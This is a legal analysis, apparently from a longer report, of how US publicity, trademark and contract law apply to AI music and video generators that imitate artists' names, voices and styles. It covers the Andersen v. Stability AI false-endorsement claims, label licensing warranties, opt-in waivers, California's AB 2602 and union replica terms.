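Video companies have been less clear about directors. When OpenAI released Sora in December 2024, it said in its safety document that the system rewrote prompts asking for the style of a living artist. OpenAI applied a similar rule to images in ChatGPT, but in 2025 it let users imitate the look of Studio Ghibli. It reasoned that a studio's style was not an individual's. Ghibli's co-founder Hayao Miyazaki was alive and closely identified with that look.

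Sora has now closed. Google, Runway and Midjourney, which also offer video generators, do not appear to have a public rule on whether users may name a living director. Their general terms forbid users to infringe other people's rights but do not specify whether using Nolan's name in a prompt does so. Marketplaces can be stricter than the companies that make the tools. Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, which covers AI images submitted for sale as stock, bars artists' names and phrases such as "in the style of" from the prompts used to make them.

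### Four things a prompt can ask for

The commentary's term "identity" covers several things that American law treats differently.

| What the user wants | What it means | Protection in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Style | A way of playing, painting or filming | None for the style itself; copyright covers particular works, and trademark law can cover a distinctive commercial appearance |
| Voice | The sound of a particular person speaking or singing | Publicity law in many states, especially for well-known voices |
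| Likeness | A recognisable face or figure | Publicity law in most states |
| Name | The words that identify the person | Publicity law against many commercial uses, and trademark law against misleading ones; neither forbids ordinary mention |

If a user asks for a new song in a named singer's voice and the result sounds like her, she has a good claim against anyone who exploits the song commercially, as Bette Midler had against Ford. Newer laws in some states go further. The singer's claim depends on the voice in the song. Her name in the prompt helps to show that the imitation was deliberate, but a company that produced the same voice from a list of adjectives would have copied her just as closely.

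The prompt "Guitar like Skunk Baxter" is a much weaker case. Jeff "Skunk" Baxter played in Steely Dan and the Doobie Brothers and recorded the solo on Donna Summer's "Hot Stuff". A developer's labels for those recordings would probably name the band or the singer rather than Baxter, so his name may have little effect on a model's output. "Guitar like early Steely Dan" might well work better.

If the prompt works, the output imitates his playing, which publicity law has not clearly protected. Baxter would have a better argument if the service sold a "Skunk Baxter" setting, since a user who types his name at home is not using it to advertise anything.

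The prompt "make it look like a Christopher Nolan movie" raises a further difficulty because, as The Trichordist concedes, a director's creative identity may be harder to separate from a collaborative work. The look people associate with Nolan owes a great deal to his cinematographers, Wally Pfister and later Hoyte van Hoytema, and the sound of his best-known films owes a great deal to the composer Hans Zimmer. A model trained on captions that mention only the director would associate their work with his name.

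No published experiment seems to have measured how including a director's name in a prompt affects a video generator's output. If the output copied a recognisable scene from *The Dark Knight*, the copyright claim would belong to Warner Bros. rather than Nolan. Nolan might have a claim of his own if the generator's developer advertised a "Nolan mode" or implied that he had approved the product.

A user could instead leave out Nolan's name and ask for large-format photography, practical effects, muted colours, a ticking score and three timelines that converge at the end. This might produce much the same film, but Nolan has no claim to any of these elements, because American copyright law excludes ideas and methods and the prompt uses no part of his identity. The law would thus let him object to some uses of his name but not to the imitation of his style, which is awkward for an argument about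 protecting the person behind the work.

### False endorsement in *Andersen v. Stability AI*

False endorsement, a trademark claim against misleadingly suggesting someone's approval, most directly fits a company's use of artists' names. To win under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, the plaintiff must show that customers were likely to be confused. Courts consider factors such as how well known the plaintiff is to those customers and whether the company meant to mislead them.

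A prompt alone is poor evidence of this, because the user supplies the name and knows that the artist is not producing the output. The case is stronger if the company itself tells customers which names to type, as a group of artists alleges Midjourney has done.

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in January 2023. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the artists originally relied on California's right of publicity as well as copyright. Judge William Orrick dismissed the publicity claims that October because the artists had not explained how any company had used their own names to advertise or sell its service, but he let them try again.

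Several more artists then joined the suit, including Rutkowski, whose name was common in prompts. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reported that the plaintiffs replaced their publicity claims with claims of false endorsement and trade dress. Their complaint described a "Midjourney Style List", which Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, had shared with users online. The list named about 4,700 artists whose styles the service could supposedly reproduce. The complaint also alleged that the company's public gallery displayed images made with some of the artists' names.

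Midjourney replied that the artists had identified nothing false. In August 2024 Orrick let the claim continue, holding that the issue was whether customers were likely to be confused, which he should decide later on the evidence. He also allowed the claim over trade dress, the distinctive appearance of a product. The artists argue that Midjourney's model can reproduce the look by which buyers recognise their work. That comes close to claiming a style, so a court may be reluctant to accept it in the end.

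According to Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a discovery order of June 2025 treated the contents of the training data as irrelevant to the false endorsement claim, while the trade dress claim required a comparison with the images the system produces. Midjourney could therefore have misled customers with the list even if it had licensed every picture it trained on. This supports the commentary's view that permission to use the work does not cover the creator's name.

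The case is moving slowly. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge has set the hearing for 29 September 2027 and has not set a trial date. The copyright claims continue against Stability, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, an AI company the artists added later. The Lanham Act claims are against Midjourney alone.

The false endorsement claim may fail on the evidence. The list mixed living artists with dead ones, and few customers would believe that Van Gogh had approved Midjourney. Judge Leval had similar doubts about the 18 performers credited on Rick Ross's mixtape. But confusion may become more plausible as more musicians agree to lend their names to a service, because customers will have more reason to assume that the others it lists have agreed too.

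Trademark owners have an easier argument when their mark appears in the result. Weld (2026), in *Judge Lets Getty's TM Claims Against Stability AI Proceed*, reported that six of Getty Images' seven claims against Stability had survived. Getty alleges that the generator produces pictures with garbled versions of its trademark. Anyone who sees such a picture sees the mark, but a name typed into a prompt normally doesn't appear in the result.

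### Naming an influence

Artists have long imitated one another's styles and said so. A guitar teacher can sell a course in playing like Baxter, and film critics call other directors' thrillers "Nolanesque". If people needed permission to name an influence, famous artists could control how others talk about art, and beginners would lose their usual way of learning it, which is imitation.

AI companies make the legal version of this argument. In October 2026 Stability, Runway and DeviantArt asked a court to dismiss a suit over about 104,000 car photographs, arguing in part that the outputs copy only a photographic "look" (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026). The argument is sound for the outputs, but it does not justify copying the photographs for training.

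The commentary replies that a generator makes "independent use of a human identity to offer a commercial product". A teacher who names Baxter still has to teach and the student still has to practise, but a paying subscriber who types his name into a generator gets a finished solo in seconds, and that solo may compete with him for work. Many people typed Rutkowski's name, which suggests that names like his helped attract users to these services.

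Charging money does not necessarily make the use of a name unlawful, however. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit ruled against the pop group New Kids on the Block, who had sued two newspapers for running paid telephone polls about which member was the most popular. The papers could not ask the question without naming the group, and they had not suggested that it endorsed the polls. In another case, a law firm had paid search engines to show its advertisement whenever someone typed the names of two rival lawyers. A Wisconsin appeals court held in *Habush v. Cannon* (2013) that this hidden use of the names did not break the state's privacy statute.

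A prompt is much like that search. The user types a name, and hidden software turns it into something a company is selling. But the law firm offered its own lawyers' services, while a generator may offer an imitation of the person named. A court could find that difference decisive for a cloned voice. It would have more trouble doing so for a style, because the same imitation would be lawful if the user had described the style without naming the person.

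The reply therefore works better against a company that publishes a list of names, sells a named setting or promises customers a particular artist than against a general-purpose tool that responds when someone types a name. A company can also avoid much of the argument by deleting names from prompts, as Suno says it does. The artist then cannot complain that their name was misused, and listeners cannot tell whose playing the music resembles.

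## Who can give permission to use a performer's identity

A service that sells songs under artists' names, as Udio's planned Starstruck would, cannot avoid the identity problem by deleting names from prompts, so it needs someone's permission to use the names. The Trichordist's editor concludes by warning labels and studios not to assume they can give this permission themselves. A copyright owner that grants an AI licence "knowing the licensee will operationalize the creator's name", the editor argues, risks liability to the AI company for breach of warranty and to the performer for breach of contract, and perhaps other claims. The editor cites no contract or court decision for this.

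### The warranty to the AI company

A warranty is a contractual promise that a stated fact is true. In a licence, the licensor typically warrants that it controls the rights it is granting and that the licensee will not infringe anyone else's rights by using them as agreed. If either statement is false, the licensee can recover its losses without showing that the licensor lied or was careless. Many licences add an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's costs if an outsider sues.

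Suppose a label licenses an album to a developer and warrants that the developer needs nobody else's consent. The developer then sells a setting named after the album's session guitarist, and the guitarist wins a publicity claim against the developer. The developer could ask the label to repay its losses, and in that case the commentary would be right.

Some AI agreements seem to contain clauses like this. In Hypebot's *How to Spot a "Covenant Not to Sue" Censorship Trap* (2026), the music lawyer Chris Castle warns songwriters about AI agreements that make them "represent and warrant that no third-party consent is needed". He is concerned about co-writers who never agreed to the deal, and he does not say whose contracts contain the clause. A label that signed such a clause without asking its session players would be taking a similar risk.

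A warranty normally covers only the rights the licence grants. A label that licenses recordings and expressly excludes performers' names has not promised the developer any right to use those names. The label may know that the developer will use them anyway, but that does not make its statement about the recordings false. The developer might also have agreed to indemnify the label.

The developer's knowledge could matter more than the label's, which the commentary stresses. In 1990 New York's highest court let CBS enforce a warranty about a magazine business it had bought, even though CBS had doubted the warranty before the sale closed. The court reasoned that the promise was part of what CBS had paid for. A federal appeals court later added an exception under which a buyer generally loses the claim if the seller disclosed the true facts beforehand and the buyer went ahead without reserving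 its rights. If a court applied the same rules to an AI licence, a label that had told the developer to get artists' consent for their names would have a good defence.

Also, the warranty claim belongs to the AI company, and the guitarist normally could not sue under the licence because he did not sign it. He might benefit indirectly, since a label that might have to pay for the misuse of his name has a reason to keep his name out of the deal.

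The licences are confidential, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much legal risk the labels face. The licences might require the labels to supply names with the recordings, and they might make either side pay if a performer sues. The musicians' lawsuit could make some of these terms public.

### The contract with the performer

To win a contract claim against a label, a performer must show that the label broke a term of their agreement and that she lost something as a result. An express term is the easiest to enforce. If a singer's contract lets the label use her name only to promote her own records, the label would break that term by authorising an AI company to sell other songs under her name. She would need evidence that the label authorised this use, because merely expecting it might not breach the contract.

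If the contract has no such term, she could invoke the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten promise that neither side will destroy the other's benefit from the deal. New York and California courts read this promise into every contract. In *Kirke La Shelle v. Paul Armstrong*, a 1933 New York case, a company was entitled to half the income from stage revivals of a play, while the other side kept the film rights. The contract was made before commercial talking pictures existed. When the other side sold the talking-picture rights, the court held that the sale had destroyed the value of a stage revival, and the company received half the proceeds.

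A good-faith claim over AI training would probably fail, because courts will not use the covenant to take away a right that the contract clearly gives. A singer could argue that AI is also a technology neither side had in mind, and that songs in her cloned voice reduce the royalties her contract was supposed to earn her. But in 2002 the same New York court ruled against the Ronettes, who had signed over their recordings in a 1963 contract that did not mention films. The court held that the unconditional transfer let the producer license "Be My Baby" for a film and keep the fee. Article 26 of the SRLA is just as broad about future media.

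A session guitarist has a better claim over his name, because neither the Ronettes' case nor Article 26 turned a right to a recording into a right to the performer's identity. But if his contract never mentions his name, it doesn't give the label permission to license the name, and the label hasn't promised not to. He might sue the developer under publicity law. To hold the label liable, he would probably have to show that it took part in the misuse, for example by offering his name to the developer as a selling point.

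The commentary's warning is therefore sound for a label that claims to license names it doesn't control or breaks a written limit on their use, but knowledge alone probably isn't enough to justify the warning.

### Name-and-likeness clauses

A performer can license their identity by contract, and featured artists routinely do. A typical recording contract lets the label use the artist's name, approved photographs and biography to market the records made under that contract, usually for as long as the label sells them. Some contracts also cover merchandise. A label might argue that a remix service is another way of selling those records. That argument would be weaker for a new song in the artist's voice, and permission to use a name and photograph does not obviously include a right to clone a voice.

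The Trichordist claimed in October that the SRLA leaves session musicians' publicity rights with them. It cites no clause, but the claim is probably right. Article 26 concerns recordings, and neither the union nor the labels appear to have publicly cited an SRLA clause that lets a label license a session player's name or likeness to someone else. However, a player may also have signed a separate release at the session, which might allow the label only to print the player's name in the credits or might allow much more.

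The guitarist may therefore have kept more of the legal rights to his identity than the singer, who has already licensed some of hers, but this helps him less than it should. The singer's name is worth more to an AI service, so the label has a commercial reason to ask for her permission.

Contestants on the television show *America's Got Talent* permanently sign away their publicity rights, even for media not yet invented, according to Mundy-Jackson's *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism* (2026). Unless courts come to share his scepticism about such contracts, broad releases remain the most serious gap in the commentary's argument, because a performer who signs one can give a company both the work and the right to exploit their identity.

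### What Warner and Universal promised

In its announcement of the Suno deal, reprinted in Barchart's *Warner Music Group and Suno Forge Groundbreaking Partnership*, Warner promised artists and songwriters "full control over whether and how" new AI-generated music uses their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions.

Universal made a similar commitment shortly before its agreement with Udio. Its chief executive, Lucian Grainge, told staff in a memo that the company "will NOT license any model that uses an artist's voice" without the artist's consent. The memo, reprinted in full in The Trichordist's *The AI “License” That Isn’t*, applied the same rule to models that build new songs from an artist's existing ones. Radio X reported that Universal's artists and songwriters could opt in to the Udio service. According to BABL AI's *Universal Music Settles With AI Startup Udio*, those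 who did would earn money from both the training and what users made.

Universal also negotiated limits on where the generated music could go. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform* describes a "walled garden" with fingerprinting and filtering, and Newsday reported that users would not be able to download songs. An artist who lets such a service use her voice is less likely to hear it in a stranger's advertisement than one whose voice is in a downloadable file.

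These promises are the labels' best answer to the commentary. Neither company claims that owning a master gives it rights to the singer's voice. Both have in effect accepted the commentary's second premise and say they are designing products around it. If the licences match the announcements, a label that passes on only the names of artists who agreed is licensing only rights it has, and it breaks no warranty or promise to those artists. Opting in could protect an artist better than the law does, for example if she lives in a state with a weak right of publicity or if copyright law would preempt her claim.

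The labels also have good commercial reasons to keep their word. They need successful artists to renew their contracts, and a service built around fans will sell better if the artists endorse it. A label that sold a star's voice without telling her would probably lose more than it earned.

Warner's promise lists compositions but not recordings, and it covers only what appears in new AI-generated music. Warner could therefore license every master it owns for training without asking anyone and still keep the promise. Complete Music Update's *Universal has settled its lawsuit with Udio* asked whether labels can put all their artists' recordings into AI deals unilaterally, and the promises about voices do not answer that question. Universal's offer of payment for training suggests that its opt-in may cover more than Warner's, though only the contract could confirm this.

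AI Musicpreneur's summary of an April 2026 Billboard investigation contrasts the public promise of Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, with the wording of actual contracts. It reports that B1 Recordings, a Sony label, claimed "unlimited, exclusive rights" to use recordings in generative AI, and that the distributor Believe's agreement allowed it to license music for training. The third contract it names came from BMG in Germany. These contracts show that companies are writing training rights into standard terms, but none of the three is Warner's, so they are not evidence that Warner broke its promise.

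Labels may not need a new clause in many older contracts to use artists' work in AI training. Talent lawyers told Billboard that labels might rely on ordinary blanket-licensing language to include the work without individual approval, according to The Executive Brief's *Artists and songwriters warn AI deals*. The Ronettes' defeat suggests that labels could win this argument in New York.

Neither company's promise includes session musicians, since record companies normally use "artist" to mean the featured performer. Suppose a singer is asked whether Udio's users may remix her 1975 album. Her answer also determines whether they can rework the guitarist's solo, although nobody asked him. He can't easily find out what she chose, either. MusicRadar's *Artists and songwriters will have full control* noted that Warner did not say which artists had agreed to take part.

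Even a featured artist may struggle to enforce a promise her label made in a press release. She could ask the label to write it into her contract as an express term. An artist with hit records could probably get this, but a new signing might not dare to ask.

### What an artist gives up by opting in

The Artist Rights Symposium, held at the University of Georgia on 19 October 2026, scheduled a panel called "Beware the AI Opt-In: Hidden Right of Publicity Waivers". Castle, whose Artist Rights Institute promoted the event, had explained in July how such a waiver might work. His main concern was the covenant not to sue, a promise never to bring certain claims. Such a covenant can cover publicity rights as well as copyright, and it can last forever, whereas a licence can expire.

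A singer might tick a box to let fans remix one song, under terms that include a permanent promise not to sue the service or its users over her name or voice. If a filter later fails and users make her voice sing racist lyrics, she may have given up the right to sue even though she never permitted that use. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a waiver of claims over future deliberate wrongdoing, but she couldn't rely on that.

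Castle lists other contract terms that could expand what the artist agreed to. One releases the company from claims over past training. Another excuses "inadvertent" failures of the company's filters, and a third adds new features automatically once most other rightsholders have accepted them. Castle is a campaigner who thinks AI companies want "to get away with it", and his checklist does not show how common these terms are, but artists can use it to check a real contract.

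Permission for one use should not count as permission for the rest. Venable's *From Litigation to Deals* (2026) notes that agreeing to one product does not imply agreeing to training or new performances. It adds that some artists may welcome fan remixes or translations of their vocals, while others will refuse. A service could ask about each use separately and show the artist examples of what users might make. The artist would also need to know the price, how long the permission lasts and whether the company can pass it on to a buyer.

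Older agreements rarely meet this standard. In a talk summarised in *WIPIP Panel 3* (2026), the legal scholar Emma Perot asked whether people consent to the use of their persona as training data, and answered "Maybe, sort of," through terms of service, contracts with publishers and agreements made before AI. Independent musicians may face the same uncertainty with their distributors. The AI company Sonilo's licence with the distributor Symphonic provides for artists to be paid for training, but Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) says the deal leaves questions about royalties, consent and creative control.

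An opt-in also means less if artists lose a lot by refusing. An artist who stays out of Universal's service naturally forgoes the income from it. Pressure becomes a problem when a label requires AI consent for a recording contract, or spends its marketing money on the artists who said yes. In the letter that The Executive Brief describes, artists objected to default opt-ins and forced AI clauses. A label could reduce the pressure by asking for AI permission in a separate document after the artist has signed the main contract.

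Artists can withdraw permission to use their names much more easily than permission to train on their recordings. A service can take a name off its menu in minutes, but it cannot readily remove a recording's influence from a trained model. Castle warns that a contract might require retraining only twice a year. The Trichordist's *Gwen Seale Discusses the Streaming Mechanicals Panel at Artist Rights Symposium 5* suggests that artists ask who would pay to remove their music and how the company would prove it was gone. An artist who is unsure could therefore reasonably let a service use her name for a year but not train on her recordings.

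### California's rule on vague replica clauses

Since January 2025 a California law known as AB 2602 has made some digital replica clauses unenforceable. It applies to contracts for personal or professional services, which would normally include a recording contract, and a clause fails if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It allows the company to use a digital replica in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person.
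2. It does not describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms.
3. The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the terms set out clearly in a signed document, nor a union whose contract expressly deals with replicas.

A clause that violates the law is unenforceable, but the rest of the contract remains valid. The law covers new performances recorded since the start of 2025, so it can apply to a clause signed years earlier. A vague description of the use is acceptable if the use is consistent with the contract and the fundamental character of the original performance. New York has a similar law.

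An eighteen-year-old singer without a lawyer might sign a contract letting a label use her voice "in any technology for any purpose". If the label then had a replica sing her next single, she could probably have the clause set aside, but a star whose lawyer negotiated the same words probably could not. Most featured artists on major labels have lawyers, so the law helps them less than it helps beginners and performers hired for a day.

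AB 2602 also fits music generators poorly because a fan's birthday song in a star's voice hardly replaces work that she would have done in person. It has no provision on training. According to Frankfurt Kurnit (2026), a law firm that advises on such contracts, California's definition of a replica covers a person's "voice or visual likeness", which probably leaves out a guitarist's playing too.

The third condition also matters to the AFM's talks with the labels. The current SRLA does not cover AI, so a musician's union membership should not make a vague replica clause enforceable. Once the SRLA expressly covers replicas, AB 2602 will leave the matter to the union's terms. If those terms are weak, some musicians could have less protection than they do now.

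### What the actors' union has won

SAG-AFTRA already has terms on digital replicas with the four record companies that the AFM is bargaining with. Its 2024 agreement requires a label to get a singer's clear and conspicuous consent, describe the intended use, and pay at least a minimum amount. The agreement expires at the end of 2026, so the labels will soon have to negotiate these terms again.

A backing singer and a guitarist can therefore work on the same song for the same label, and only the singer has a union right to refuse a replica. The AFM can reasonably argue that the labels have already accepted the principle of consent. The labels can answer that a voice identifies a person, while a rhythm guitar part usually doesn't. That is a fair point about cloning, but it doesn't explain why a label should need permission to use a singer's name or face and not a guitarist's.

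Actors have the most detailed terms. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that members ratified a four-year film and television contract in June, with 91.42 per cent of returned ballots in favour. The union's president, Sean Astin, said the new deal built on the gains of 2023, when the main replica rules entered the contract.

Those rules distinguish between two ways of making a replica. If a studio scans an actor during a job and uses the replica to perform scenes she would otherwise have acted, it must generally pay her for the days she would have worked. If it builds the replica from existing footage without her participation, it must negotiate a fee, for which the contract sets no minimum. In both cases it generally needs her consent to a reasonably specific description of the use. If she gives that consent in her employment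 contract, it must be conspicuous and separately signed or initialled. The rules make exceptions, including for uses that the First Amendment protects.

Under the 2023 contract, a studio must bargain with an actor and get consent if it types the actor's name and a facial feature into a generator and the invented character has that actor's recognisable eyes, nose, mouth or ears. Of the union terms described here, this comes closest to addressing the commentary's complaint about names, but it applies only when the result resembles the actor.

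Union terms can be hard to apply as well. After a July discussion among advertisers, agencies and talent representatives, Loeb & Loeb's *AI Issues with Talent and Production Roundtable* (2026) reported that people using SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract were still working out how to distinguish a replica from older digital techniques. A contract also binds only the companies that sign it. A studio might need an actor's consent to use a replica in its own film, while an unrelated AI company would be bound only by publicity law and any licence it had signed.

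Musicians and directors don't have even this much protection. The AFM is asking for consent in the SRLA talks, but a clause that copied the singers' terms word for word would protect members' voices, and few of them record vocals. To be of much use to them, the clause would have to cover names, likenesses and recognisable performances on an instrument. The published summaries of the directors' 2026 contract mention no rule about directors' names. As far as those summaries show, a studio would not need to ask Christopher Nolan before typing his name into a video generator to give another director's film his look.
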